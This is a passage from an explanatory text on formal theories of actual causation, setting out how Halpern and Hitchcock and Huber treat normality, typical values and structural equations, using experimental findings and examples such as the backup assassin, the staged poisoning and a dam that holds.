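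Sytsma and colleagues gave 151 people one of three versions of the story. Either the assistant's behaviour was unusual for the group, or the professor's was, or neither was. They then ran a variant that didn't say who was allowed to take pens, in case the stated rule had hidden an effect of frequency. In further studies, they varied the individuals' habits. As they predicted, the group's habits made no difference, and people were more willing to call someone a cause when that person had acted as they usually did.

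In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose then tested the Halpern-Pearl definition and Halpern and Hitchcock's amendment directly, in 17 studies. "FAD" stands for "folk attribution desideratum", the requirement that a theory of actual causation agree with ordinary people's judgments. In their main story, a computer system crashes if two people are logged in at once. Lauren and Jane both log in, and it crashes. In some versions, a company policy permits Lauren but not Jane to log in; other versions have no policy. The system is either faulty or designed for a single user. The averages below are again on a scale from 1 to 7.

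| System | Policy | Lauren caused the crash | Jane caused the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | forbids Jane to log in | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Faulty | none | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Designed for one user | forbids Jane to log in | 2.08 | 5.44 |
| Designed for one user | none | 3.18 | 3.23 |

The crash depends on both women logging in, so the Halpern-Pearl definition counts both as causes in every row. Livengood and colleagues argue that the amended definition also counts both, because Lauren is allowed but not required to log in, so a world in which she doesn't is no less normal than the actual one.

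Grading causes by their witnesses would make Jane the better cause when she breaks the policy, which could explain the first and third rows. It does not explain why people denied that either woman was a cause when there was no policy. Halpern and Hitchcock could answer that people hesitate to name a cause when another is just as good, but the last study removed Jane and had the system crash if anyone logged in. People still denied that Lauren caused the crash, with an average of 2.70. When a second page added information about what she was permitted to do, the average rose to 5.56. Describing her action as usual or unusual, for her or for her colleagues, had no relevant effect.

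Livengood and colleagues propose keeping the amended definition but changing what determines the normality ordering. If doing what one is permitted to do always counts as normal, Lauren's logging in is normal, the world where she doesn't log in is less normal, and she is not a cause. When there is no policy, neither woman is a cause, for the same reason. This fits their data, but it means that frequency has no effect in such cases, and the proposal may not extend to inanimate causes such as wires and weather. They tentatively expect that it will, because people tend to see nature as an agent.

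Some evidence suggests that frequency affects causal judgments even in stories that aren't about rules. In a 2015 study by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, Alex wins a game by getting heads on a coin and a high enough total on two dice. People agreed more that Alex won because of the coin when the dice had to total more than 2, which is almost certain, than when they had to total more than 11, which is very unlikely. Livengood and colleagues reply that "because" and "caused" are not interchangeable. When they asked whether the system crashed because Lauren logged in, the average rating was 4.03, compared with 2.70 for the "caused" wording.

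Psychologists have also proposed a numerical measure of causal strength that fits the result about the coin. Let p and q be probabilities representing how normal the candidate cause and the other event are, respectively. With probability 1 − p, one imagines the candidate absent and checks whether the outcome disappears. With probability p, one imagines it present, lets the other event vary, and checks whether the outcome still occurs.

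- If the outcome needs both events, the strength is (1 − p) + pq.
- If either event is enough, the strength is p.

For the coin, p is 1/2. The chance of rolling more than 2 with the dice is 35/36, so the coin's strength is about 0.99. The chance of rolling more than 11 is 1/36, which gives the coin a strength of about 0.51. The measure also predicts that an abnormal event is a stronger cause when both events are necessary but a weaker one when either is enough. Experiments have confirmed this reversal.

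Halpern and Hitchcock's grading gives the right result for the coin, because the witness in which Alex throws tails also includes the successful dice throw, and that witness is more normal when a successful dice throw is likely. But the grading cannot produce the reversal, because in the forest fire the lightning and the match share a single witness, the world with neither, which makes them equally good causes however unusual one of them is.

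### Finding good targets for intervention

Hitchcock and Knobe also ask why people would want a concept of causation that depends on norms. They answer that the equations identify everything one could change to get a different outcome, while judgments of actual causation pick out what one should change. A student who fails a test would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher beforehand, or if the student had drunk less the night before, but only the second possibility is worth thinking about. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people's ordinary criteria for causation, whatever they are, tend to pick out good targets for intervention, and that this makes the concept worth having, though they don't define a cause as the best target.

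Different norms give different reasons for changing the abnormal factor:

- **Frequency.** A reviewer rejects a paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. The author could send the next paper to someone else or stop writing "and". Finding another reviewer is the better strategy, because it will also work in ordinary cases.
- **Morality.** Stopping the professor from taking pens would prevent the receptionist's problem, and so would stopping the assistant. But stopping the assistant would leave the wrong in place and inconvenience someone who had done nothing wrong.
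- **Proper functioning.** A factory worker forgets to oil a machine and it breaks down. A colleague with other duties could have oiled it, but giving her the job might disrupt something else, and the two would then have to coordinate. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the worker who forgot an average of 3.34 as a cause, and the colleague 0.37.

The case of the doctor and the drug is different because the outcome was good. Suppose the hospital now wants more patients to get the drug. Encouraging doctors would work, but encouraging pharmacists would achieve little, since they already sign such requests and doctors would still refuse. Hitchcock and Knobe conclude that here too the abnormal factor is the right target.

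### Huber's case for purely descriptive normality

In the book draft *Causality, Counterfactuals, and Belief*, Huber (2023) accepts that normality helps people choose interventions but argues that only descriptive normality, which concerns how things typically are, can do this.

Preventing a forest fire means changing something from its actual, abnormal value to its normal one, for example by stopping the arsonist. Changing the doctor's decision to its normal value would be a mistake, because the patient would not have got the drug if the doctor had refused as usual. To produce more recoveries, the hospital has to leave the doctor's decision as it was and make such decisions normal. A new policy could make them normal in the descriptive sense by leading doctors to approve the drug routinely, but it could not make a decision good if it was bad in itself.

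In Huber's other example, a boat will sink unless somebody is thrown overboard. Let T = 1 if a person is thrown out and S = 1 if the boat sinks, with S = 1 − T. Someone throws a person out, and this causes the boat to stay afloat. If the purpose of naming a cause were to make it morally normal, the advice would be to make it right to throw people overboard, which nobody can do.

Huber compares normality to probability in decision theory. Someone choosing an act needs to know both how likely each result is and how much it matters, which are separate pieces of information. A judgment of actual causation should supply the first kind and leave the values to whoever has to act. Moral norms and norms of proper functioning are then useful only as signs of what typically happens.

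This does not refute what Hitchcock and Knobe say about the drug, since they discuss it under frequency and advise changing what doctors do, not what is right. But it reveals a gap in their moral argument. Preferring to change what is bad makes sense when one wants to prevent an outcome. When a wrong act has a good result, calling it the cause draws attention to something one shouldn't encourage. Hitchcock and Knobe claim only that people's criteria lead to good interventions in general, which could still be true if people mostly look for causes when something has gone wrong.

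Huber also has to explain why participants' judgments follow rules and values. He suggests that they systematically confuse what is the case with what ought to be, a mistake like ignoring base rates or judging a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts. He adds that the rest of his theory does not depend on this explanation.

This explanation has drawbacks, though. Probability theory gives an independent standard that shows people's estimates are wrong, but actual causation has no such standard, and its definitions are mostly tested against people's judgments. If the judgments about the pens are mistakes, the judgments about the antidote might be too, and those were a main reason for adding normality. The philosophers in Hitchcock and Knobe's study showed the same pattern as everyone else, although they should be better than most people at telling facts from values. And if Livengood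 and colleagues are right, people judging other people respond to the norms that Huber excludes and ignore the frequencies he keeps.

### When a rule conflicts with the equations

The choice between these views affects the formal theory because rules, unlike frequencies, need not reflect how a system behaves. Suppose the assistant and the professor each take a pen on almost every working day. Under the equation N = min(A, P), the receptionist then runs out on most days. If the department also requires her to always have a pen for messages, then having pens left is normal in the prescriptive sense, even though it is rare.

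A modeler who takes the typical values of A and P from people's habits and the typical value of N from this requirement gets A = 1, P = 1 and N = 0. In that world both people take pens and some are still left, which violates the equation for N. Because every variable has its typical value, Halpern and Hitchcock's rule of thumb ranks this illegal world above all the legal ones, which contradicts their assumption that variables typically obey their equations. Huber requires only descriptive typicality to respect the equations, and leaves the evaluative part of normality out of his models.

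## How typical values come into conflict with the equations

In the example of the receptionist's pens, the conflict came from mixing people's habits with a rule. Typical values can also conflict with the equations when all of them describe what usually happens, as in the story of the assassin and the backup.

### Why variables should typically obey their equations

Halpern and Hitchcock assume that endogenous variables typically depend on one another as the equations describe, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. They want the consequences of what is typical to be typical too. For example, if dry summers are typical in a region and a dry summer lowers the river, then a low river in summer should also be typical, without anyone having to add this to the model.

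The assumption also covers the consequences of atypical events. Huber points out that although a forest is more typical without a fire than with one, lightning followed by a fire is more typical than lightning without one.

Another reason for the assumption is that it reduces how much information must be stored. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* describes a doctor who considers whether a patient's headaches come from stress, constricted blood vessels, a head injury or the use of aspirin. Including the headaches, there are five binary variables and 32 worlds, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible strict orders. With 50 variables, storing the equations and the ordering entry by entry would take roughly 50 × 2⁵⁰ bits, far more than anyone could remember. If variables typically obey their equations, the doctor can derive most of the ordering from the equations and memorize only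 the exceptions. In the forest fire example, the fire equation and the fact that lightning and dropped matches are both atypical determine how all eight worlds compare, provided that worlds count as incomparable when nothing ranks one above the other.

The assumption causes no trouble in the forest fire example. When L and M have their typical values, no lightning and no match, the equation gives FF its typical value, no fire. The world in which every variable has its typical value therefore obeys the fire equation. In general, such a world obeys the equations exactly when each equation gives a typical output for typical inputs. Hitchcock's Principle of Sufficient Reason requires equations to do this, though he allowed that some models violate it.

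### The backup assassin without a readiness variable

The simplified model of the backup assassin, which assumes that the backup is ready, is one of these. Its equations are B = 1 − A (the backup poisons the drink if the assassin doesn't) and D = max(A, B) (the victim dies if either poisons it). In the actual case, A = 1, B = 0 and D = 1.

Poisoning a drink is immoral, illegal and rare, so A = 0 and B = 0 are typical by any of the usual standards. D = 0 is typical too, since people usually survive a drink. But if A = 0, the first equation makes B = 1, so the assassin's typical behaviour leads to atypical behaviour by the backup.

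| A | B | D | What happens | Variables with atypical values | Variables that violate their equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no poison, victim lives | none | B |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no poison, victim dies | D | B, D |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | backup's poison, victim lives | B | D |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | backup's poison, victim dies | B, D | none |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | assassin's poison, victim lives | A | D |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | assassin's poison, victim dies (actual) | A, D | none |
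| 1 | 1 | 0 | poison from both, victim lives | A, B | B, D |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | poison from both, victim dies | A, B, D | B |

The world with no poison and a living victim is the most normal if we rank worlds by typical values. But it violates the equations, because the backup doesn't poison the drink when the assassin does nothing. If we rank worlds by whether they obey the equations, it falls below the two worlds in which exactly one person poisons the drink and the victim dies, which rank first.

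The peaceful world is also the only witness for the assassin's poison being a cause of the death. The verdict on the assassin therefore depends on how this world compares with the actual one:

- If typical values take priority, the witness is more normal than the actual world, and the poison is a cause.
- If the equations take priority, the witness is less normal, and the poison is not a cause.
- If neither takes priority, the two worlds are incomparable, and the poison is again not a cause.

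If the equations take priority, so that legal worlds always rank above illegal ones, the result is even stranger, because nothing in the model caused the victim's death. A witness for any cause of the death must be a world in which the victim lives, but the victim dies in both legal worlds, so every witness would be illegal.

Halpern and Hitchcock give typical values priority here. They find it natural to treat both poisonings as atypical, rank the witness above the actual world and count the assassin's act as a cause. They mention that this departs from their assumption about the equations only later, when they discuss the staged poisoning.

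Huber makes the opposite choice. Hitchcock had sent him a version of the story with guns instead of poison, as a possible counterexample to Huber's requirement that the ordering respect the equations. The requirement implies that, if the assassin doesn't shoot, it is more typical for the backup to shoot than for nobody to shoot. Huber accepts this because the backup would shoot if the assassin didn't. On his view, if q would be true if p were, then the most typical worlds with both p and q are more typical than the most typical worlds with p but not q.

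That seems right as a claim about what to expect from this backup once the assassin has held fire. But Huber's requirement also ranks the actual world, which obeys both equations, as more normal than the witness, the world in which nobody shoots. Under his repaired definition, the witness must be at least as normal as the most normal world in which the backup doesn't shoot. The backup doesn't shoot in the actual world, so the witness fails this condition and the assassin's shot does not count as a cause of the death. This is a serious flaw, since preemption is one of the main problems these definitions are meant to solve.

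### A policy that the professor ignores

Rules can produce a different kind of conflict, in which the typical value of one variable depends on another variable that has no effect on it. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* illustrates this by adding the department's policy to the pen story. Professor Smith and an administrative assistant take the last two pens, which later causes a problem. The variables are:

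- CP = 1 if the department chair forbids faculty members to take pens, and 0 if not
- PS = 1 if Professor Smith takes a pen, and 0 if not
- AA = 1 if the assistant takes a pen, and 0 if not
- PO = 1 if the problem occurs, and 0 if not

The problem occurs if both take a pen, so PO = min(PS, AA). Professor Smith deliberately ignores the policy, so the equation for PS gives 1 whether CP is 0 or 1. But when CP = 1, taking a pen violates a norm, so the typical value of PS is 0.

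| When the chair forbids it, Smith | Follows the policy? | Obeys the equation for PS? |
|---|---|---|
| takes a pen (PS = 1) | no | yes |
| takes no pen (PS = 0) | yes | no |

People in Knobe and Fraser's experiment agreed that Professor Smith caused the problem. The amended definition matches that judgment only if there is a witness in which the policy is in force, the assistant takes a pen and Smith does not. This world violates the equation for PS, but it has to be at least as normal as the actual world.

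If legal worlds always ranked above illegal ones, Smith would not be a cause of the problem. The assistant still could be, because the world in which only Smith takes a pen obeys the equations for PS and PO. If leaving a pen were also as normal for an assistant as taking one, the assistant would be a cause and Smith would not, the reverse of what people said.

*Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* uses this case to argue that the equations should be separate from the normality ordering. A model should be able to represent both that Smith would take a pen despite the policy and that doing so breaks a rule, and a single ordering cannot represent both.

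Huber replies that the policy creates an obligation, which is different from what typically happens. Smith shouldn't take a pen but still would, so taking one is more typical for him in the descriptive sense. This removes the conflict, but it also removes the reason for singling out Smith, since his behaviour is no longer atypical. The reply also doesn't help with the backup assassin, because poisonings are rare as well as forbidden.

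### Ranking the ways one variable depends on another

The staged poisoning shows why simply giving typical values priority over the equations won't work either. The first bodyguard adds an antidote (A = 1), the second then adds poison (P = 1), and the victim survives (VS = 1). The equations are P = A and VS = max(A, 1 − P). A and P are both typically 0, which fits the equation for P, since the second bodyguard adds no poison if there is no antidote.

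The witness for the antidote as a cause of survival is the world where the victim is poisoned, gets no antidote and dies. P has the same value there as in the actual world, and A has a more typical value. The death doesn't make the witness less normal, because it follows from the poison by the equation for VS. The witness therefore seems more normal than the actual world, so the antidote counts as a cause, although most people deny that it is one.

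Halpern and Hitchcock see a subtle mistake in this reasoning. The value of P is not set from outside the model, because it depends on A. One should therefore rank the different ways in which P could depend on A as well as the values of P. From most to least typical, they are:

1. P = 0 whatever A is. The second bodyguard means no harm and never adds poison.
2. P = A. The second bodyguard wants to stage a rescue and adds poison only after the antidote.
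3. P = 1 whatever A is. The second bodyguard wants to kill the victim.

In the actual world, P depends on A in the second way. Halpern and Hitchcock treat the witness, in which there is poison but no antidote, as a case of the third way. The witness has a more typical value of A than the actual world but a less typical way for P to depend on A, so the two worlds are incomparable. The antidote is therefore not a cause.

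The same approach supports their verdict on the backup assassin. Having no backup (B = 0 whatever A is) is more typical than having one who steps in when needed (B = 1 − A). The witness, in which neither person poisons the drink, fits the more typical arrangement and has the more typical value of A. It is therefore more normal than the actual world, so the assassin's poison is a cause.

The table compares this approach with two simpler ones. The middle columns show how the witness compares with the actual world.

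| Basis for the ranking | Backup assassin | Staged poisoning | What counts as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical values of A and of B or P | more normal | more normal | poison and antidote |
| Typical value of A, and whether B or P obeys its equation | incomparable | incomparable | neither |
| Typical value of A, and how B or P depends on A | more normal | incomparable | poison only |

The two stories have isomorphic models, so checking whether the variables obey their equations cannot distinguish the stories. In each case, the witness violates the equation for the middle variable, B or P, but in one story the violation suggests that there was no accomplice, and in the other it suggests that a bodyguard is a murderer.

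Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that their treatment of the staged poisoning makes an exception to their assumption about the equations, since they treat never adding poison as more typical than obeying the actual equation, P = A. The exception doesn't affect the verdict on the antidote, which only requires adding poison without an antidote to be less typical than obeying P = A. The assumption already implies this. The exception is needed for the backup assassin, where violating the equation has to count as more typical than obeying it.

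Halpern had proposed a simpler version of the idea in 2008. Hitchcock's equation P = A makes the antidote a cause of the poison. Halpern thought it more suitable to capture the second bodyguard's intentions by saying that the second bodyguard doesn't normally add poison if the first doesn't add the antidote. But if this statement about normality replaces the equation, intervening on A no longer changes P. The model then implies that the victim would have died if someone had stopped the first bodyguard, whereas in the story the drink would have been safe. The 2015 treatment avoids this problem by keeping the equation and ranking it against the alternatives.

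### A dam that holds

An anonymous referee gave Halpern and Hitchcock another difficult case. There is abnormally heavy rain, but a dam holds and a town escapes a flood. Let R = 1 if there is heavy rain, H = 1 if the dam holds and T = 1 if the town stays dry. The dam holds whether or not there is heavy rain, so the equation for H always gives 1. The town stays dry if there is no heavy rain or if the dam holds, so T = max(1 − R, H).

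The town would have flooded if the dam had broken, so the dam's holding is a but-for cause of the town not flooding. But dams typically hold. The witness, in which it rains heavily and the dam breaks, has the same value of R as the actual world but a less typical value of H. The witness is therefore less normal than the actual world, so the dam's holding does not count as a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest making the typical value of H depend on R. A dam breaking is atypical in ordinary weather but would not be in such heavy rain. The witness is then no less normal than the actual world, so the dam's holding is a cause. As in the pen policy case, what typically happens depends on something that does not affect what actually happens. This dam would hold in any weather, but the ordering reflects what one could expect of a dam in such a storm.

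The suggestion works less well for strong dams. Suppose that engineers built this one to withstand twice as much rain as fell. Breaking would then be atypical even in this storm, both because such dams hardly ever break and because they are supposed to hold. The witness becomes less normal again, so the dam no longer counts as a cause. The suggestion therefore gives better dams less credit for protecting the town, which seems backwards.

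Halpern and Hitchcock also report another referee's objection that, on their account, a typical event can never be a cause if its absence would be atypical. Nappo's example of railway engineers who clear the line before every train raises a similar problem. Halpern and Hitchcock can answer that the equations still show how the town depends on the dam, and that people take a reliable dam for granted, as they do the oxygen in a fire. But after the storm, the residents would probably still say that the dam had saved them.

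### What ranking ways of depending costs

The ordering is supposed to rank worlds, but a world doesn't fully determine how one variable depends on another, since it gives P a single value and leaves open what P would have been if A had been different. In the staged poisoning, the actual world contains both antidote and poison, which is equally compatible with a second bodyguard who wants to stage a rescue and one who wants to kill the victim. We know the bodyguard's motive only because we know the equation for P. In the witness, an intervention overrides that equation, so the second bodyguard could be read as having either motive.

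Poison without an antidote also fits a fourth possibility that Halpern and Hitchcock leave out, P = 1 − A, where the second bodyguard adds poison only if there is no antidote. The omission doesn't matter here, because such a bodyguard would be a murderer too. But the interpretation matters more for the backup assassin. The witness, in which nobody poisons the drink, fits a world without a willing backup, but it also fits B = A, where the backup adds poison only if the assassin has already done so. This arrangement might not be more typical than the actual one. If it isn't, reading the witness this way would make it less normal than the actual world or incomparable with it, and the assassin's poison would no longer be a cause.

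One way to settle this would be to assign each world the most typical way of depending that is compatible with its values. This gives the desired verdict in both stories:

- **Backup assassin:** The actual world and the witness are both compatible with there being no willing backup, so they differ only in A, which is more typical in the witness. The assassin's poison is a cause.
- **Staged poisoning:** The actual world is compatible with P = A, while the witness is compatible only with a murderous bodyguard. The witness has a more typical value of A but a less typical way for P to depend on A, so the antidote is not a cause.

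Halpern and Hitchcock don't state such a rule, but without one it is unclear how to apply their approach to a new case.

Ranking the ways a variable can depend on others also loses some of the compactness that the assumption about the equations was meant to provide. A binary variable can depend on one other binary variable in four ways, but on four others in 65,536 ways. Nobody would rank all of these, so the modeler has to choose a few that seem relevant.

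That choice gives the modeler a lot of freedom, because the assumption about the equations holds only when there is no specific reason to depart from it. In the story of the backup assassin, the exception produces the desired verdict, and one may suspect that it was made for that purpose. Halpern and Hitchcock have a good answer for the two bodyguards, because few people would deny that a murderous bodyguard is less typical than a deceitful one, and the law ranks intentions similarly. They also show how to avoid the exception by adding a variable for the second bodyguard's intentions. The dam example is harder to defend this way, because the modeler has to decide whether the comparison is with this dam or with dams in general, and that decision determines whether the dam counts as having saved the town.

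## Conditions under which an ordering respects the equations

Halpern and Hitchcock let a modeler depart from the equations wherever there is a specific reason to. Huber allows no exceptions, because he also wants to derive the equations from the normality ordering. In his 2013 paper, he argues that if the ordering meets certain conditions, it determines what would have happened under different suppositions, and the equations follow from that.

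The ordering has to agree with the equations, so a world that violates some equations should be more typical than one that violates those equations and others. But often each of two worlds violates an equation that the other obeys, and these pairs need a rule too.

### Halpern-dominance

For a world w, let V*(w) be the set of endogenous variables whose equations w violates. If w is legal, this set is empty. The ancestors of a variable are its parents, their parents and so on, which is everything upstream of it in the model. To compare two worlds, Huber ignores the violations they share:

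- w weakly Halpern-dominates w′ if every variable that is in V*(w) but not in V*(w′) has an ancestor that is in V*(w′) but not in V*(w).
- w strongly Halpern-dominates w′ if w weakly dominates w′ and w′ does not weakly dominate w.

A world w weakly dominates w′ when, for each equation that only w violates, there is one further upstream that only w′ violates. This holds trivially if w obeys every equation that w′ obeys. In an acyclic model, two worlds weakly dominate each other only when they violate exactly the same equations, because otherwise each violation found in only one of the worlds would need another such violation upstream of it, without end.

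Let κ_u be the ranking function for context u, in which lower ranks are more typical. A model respects the equations if the following holds for all worlds w and w′:

- If w strongly Halpern-dominates w′, then κ_u(w) < κ_u(w′) in every context u.

So the dominating world has the lower rank and is more typical. Huber credits this formulation to Halpern, who accepts something like it only as a default.

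### Why one early violation outweighs many later ones

Suppose an approaching storm lowers the air pressure, and three barometers in a room all read low. If someone pushed all three needles to "high", the pressure would still be low. That world violates three equations, one for each barometer. In another world, the storm is approaching but the pressure is high, and all three barometers therefore read high. This world violates only the equation for the pressure.

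If the world with fewer violations were always closer to what happened, the second world would be the closer one, and it would be true that pushing the needles would have raised the pressure. An intervention leaves everything upstream unchanged, so an ordering that agrees with interventions must rank the world with three violated barometer equations as closer. Halpern-dominance does this because the pressure is an ancestor of all three readings, and it would do the same with a thousand barometers.

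"Early" means early in the causal order. A violation outweighs only violations downstream of it, so the constraint does not rank a world with one faulty barometer against a world with a different faulty barometer.

Ranks that meet the constraint always exist. One way to construct them is to list the endogenous variables in causal order and give the last variable's equation a weight of 1, the one before it 2, the one before that 4, and so on. A world's rank is the sum of the weights of the equations it violates. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. In the barometer example, violating the equation for the pressure adds 8 to the rank, and violating all three barometer equations adds 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

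Huber presents his constraints as a precise version of a ranking of miracles that David Lewis proposed in 1979. A miracle, in Lewis's sense, is an event that breaks the laws of the actual world. To find the closest world where some supposition is true, Lewis gives first priority to avoiding big, widespread and varied miracles, second to keeping as large a region of space and time as possible exactly as it actually was, and third to avoiding even small, local miracles.

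Lewis ranks miracles by size, whereas Huber ranks violations by their place in the causal order. The philosopher James Woodward pointed out in 2003 that Lewis's system can put a miracle in the wrong place, because whether it favours many late miracles or a single early one depends on how many causes the effects have. Someone who works with interventions prefers the late miracles, however many there are.

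A drawback of this improvement is that Huber uses the causal order to decide which worlds are close, since he needs to know which variables are upstream of others. Lewis could not do this because he hoped to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals. Huber's ranking is also relative to a model, while Lewis's concerned the laws of nature and whole worlds.

### Two constraints on the backup assassin

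If A is exogenous in the simplified story of the assassin and the backup, the only equations are B = 1 − A for the backup and D = max(A, B) for the victim's death. Under the constraint, violating the equation for B is worse than violating the one for D, because B is an ancestor of D.

The ranks in the table give one ordering that respects the equations. Violating the equation for B adds 4 to the rank, violating the equation for D adds 2, and poisoning by the assassin, which is atypical, adds 1.

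| A | B | D | Equations violated | Rank | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none | 1 | actual world |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | D | 2 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | D | 3 | |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | B | 4 | witness |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | B | 5 | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | B, D | 6 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | B, D | 7 | |

The exact ranks could be different, but the witness must rank higher than the actual world, because the actual world strongly dominates it. The gap must be at least two ranks, because the worlds that violate only the equation for D rank between the two. Making the assassin's act more atypical does not change this, since the actual world is legal and must rank below every illegal world. The assassin's poison therefore does not count as a cause under Huber's 2013 constraint, whatever values are typical.

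In the 2023 draft of a book that Oxford University Press published in April 2026, Huber separates a narrower condition from this constraint. A model "respects the causal structure" if strong dominance implies a lower rank for pairs of worlds that differ only in a single endogenous variable. The original constraint, which covers all pairs, becomes a second condition that he now uses only for backtracking counterfactuals, such as "if the barometer had read high, there would have been no storm".

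With A = 0, the narrower constraint still ranks all four worlds in the order shown in the table. With A = 1, it makes the actual world the most typical and (1, 1, 0) the least, but leaves (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) unranked against each other because they differ in two variables. Since A is exogenous, every comparison keeps it fixed, so a world where A = 0 is never ranked against one where A = 1, even through a chain of other worlds. The witness (0, 0, 0) and the actual world (1, 0, 1) are therefore unranked against each other.

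This allows the verdict that the assassin's poison caused the death, but does not guarantee it. Suppose that violating the equation for D adds 1 to a world's rank, violating the one for B adds 2, and the assassin's act adds a. The witness has rank 2 and the actual world has rank a. Under Huber's repaired definition of actual causation, the witness must be at least as typical as the most typical world with B = 0, so the poison is a cause only if a is at least 2.

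The assassin's act then counts as a cause only if it is at least as exceptional as the backup's failure to step in. The more reliable the backup, the harder it becomes to count the assassin as a cause. This seems wrong, because the assassin killed the victim with the same poison in the same drink however reliable the backup was. Huber could reply that his subject is the theory of counterfactuals, not a definition of actual causation, but he does offer his ranks as a way to determine which values are normal in such a definition.

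### Equations that only copy a value

Neither constraint would be plausible if it applied to every equation in Halpern and Hitchcock's models. In their model of the forest fire, L (lightning) and M (match) copy the two parts of U, which are both 1 in the actual context. The world with no lightning, no match and no fire therefore violates the equations for L and M, while the actual world violates none.

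The quiet forest is more typical than the burning one, but the unrestricted constraint would reverse this order if it covered these equations. The match would then no longer be a cause of the fire, because the quiet forest is the witness for the match.

Huber concludes that the problem is in the model. Nobody has said what U stands for, so there is no reason to find it strange when the value for lightning differs from the value of U. If U is removed and L and M are made exogenous, only the fire equation is left, and worlds that violate it are less typical than worlds that obey it.

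The assassin's variable, A, has to be exogenous for the same reason. If A copied some variable U, in the actual context every world without the assassin's poison would violate an equation. Even the world where the backup steps in as planned would be illegal.

### Halpern and Hitchcock's default rules

*Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* contains a weaker link between equations and normality, in the form of two rules that apply unless the modeler states otherwise:

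- **Normal Causality:** for each endogenous variable X without exogenous parents, there are two levels of typicality, d⁺ and d⁻, with d⁺ higher. X has level d⁺ when it obeys its equation and d⁻ when it violates it.
- **Minimality:** levels that belong to different variables are incomparable.

The first rule leaves out variables with exogenous parents, which has the same effect as Huber's removal of U. The modeler has to state the typical values of those variables separately. For the forest fire, the whole extended model then takes three lines:

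1. FF = max(L, M).
2. No lightning is more typical than lightning.
3. No match is more typical than a match.

Comparing two worlds means comparing the level of each variable in the first with its level in the second. For example, the world with a match and a fire is incomparable with the world where a fire starts without lightning or a match. The first has an atypical match, the second has a fire that violates its equation, and the three lines don't determine which is less normal.

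Huber's unrestricted constraint requires the world with the match to be more typical because that world is legal. The default rules are therefore weaker than that constraint, even when the modeler makes no exceptions.

Eight worlds have 8! = 40,320 possible strict orders, so it takes 16 bits to store one. With the equation already in the model, the two statements about lightning and matches take only one bit each. The equations are also much smaller when each variable depends on only a few others. In a model with 50 binary variables, each with at most three parents, 50 × 2³ = 400 entries are enough, instead of 50 × 2⁴⁹.

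Sometimes a variable has many parents but a simple equation. The result of an election with 11 voters and two candidates depends on all 11 votes, which can be cast in 2,048 ways, but the rule "the candidate with at least six votes wins" gives the winner in every case.

A modeler can also compare levels across variables. Suppose that an arsonist's match is less typical than lightning, and that no match is more typical than no lightning. The four levels, from most to least typical, are then no match, no lightning, lightning, and match. A fire started by lightning is therefore more normal than one started by a match.

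Under the paper's rule, one world is at least as normal as another if, for each level in the second, the first contains one at least as high. The rule allows the same level in the first world to be compared with two levels in the second. In this example, "no match" is the highest of the four levels, so it could be compared with both "no match" and "no lightning". A forest struck by lightning would then count as just as normal as a quiet one. Pairing the levels one to one avoids this.

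One attraction of the approach is that people can argue for an ordering one variable at a time. A prosecutor in an arson case would argue that nobody could have foreseen the lightning, that lighting fires in the forest was illegal at that time of year, and that a forest fire was the expected result of doing so. Together these claims determine the ordering of all eight worlds, so she doesn't need to persuade the jury of the ranking directly.

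Exceptions are also easy to add. In the story of the backup assassin, the witness and the actual world are incomparable by default. If the modeler adds one line making B = 0 typical whatever the value of A, the witness becomes more normal than the actual world, and the assassin's poison is a cause. Huber's unrestricted constraint excludes this kind of line.

### Working out counterfactuals from ranks

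Huber refuses such exceptions because if an illegal world could rank below the legal alternative, the ranks would yield the wrong equation. In his framework, each world has its own ranking function, and "if p were true, q would be true" holds at a world if q is true in all the lowest-ranked worlds where p is true. An equation holds if, for every way of fixing all the other variables, the lowest-ranked world gives the remaining variable the value that the equation specifies.

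Typicality alone does not give the right counterfactuals. In the story with both lightning and a match, the lightning would have started a fire even without the match. But the most typical world without a match has no lightning either, so typicality alone implies that there would have been no fire.

Huber therefore adds a condition called focus on actuality. If one world departs from the actual values of some exogenous variables, and another departs from those and others, the first must have the lower rank. This condition takes priority, and the equations then rank worlds with the same exogenous values. Under this condition, the closest world without a match in the fire example still has the lightning, and the forest burns.

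One can turn ranks of the first kind into ranks of the second by adding a penalty for each exogenous variable that differs from its actual value. The penalty has to be larger than any existing rank. In the table for the backup assassin, the highest rank is 7, so the penalty is 8. Since A is actually 1, every world with A = 0 gets 8 more. Subtracting 1 from all the ranks then brings the actual world back to 0. The resulting ranks give these answers:

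| Supposition | Candidate worlds (A, B, D), with new ranks | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | (0, 1, 1): 7; (0, 1, 0): 9; (0, 0, 0): 11; (0, 0, 1): 13 | The backup poisons the drink and the victim dies |
| A = 0 and B = 0 | (0, 0, 0): 11; (0, 0, 1): 13 | The victim lives |
| D = 0 | (1, 0, 0): 2; (1, 1, 0): 6; (0, 1, 0): 9; (0, 0, 0): 11 | The assassin still poisons the drink |

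Intervening on the equations gives the same answers. The original ranks would have given a different answer to the last question because the lowest-ranked world with a living victim was (0, 1, 0), implying that the assassin would not have poisoned the drink if the victim had lived.

Huber proves three main results about such models:

1. If an extended causal model respects the equations, there is a model with only ranking functions in which exactly the same equations hold.
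2. If the model is focused on actuality and, among worlds with the same exogenous values, respects the equations, then the ranks and the equations agree about every counterfactual that the equations cover.
3. If a model respects the equations, adding the penalties produces a model that meets the conditions of the second result, and the equations stay the same.

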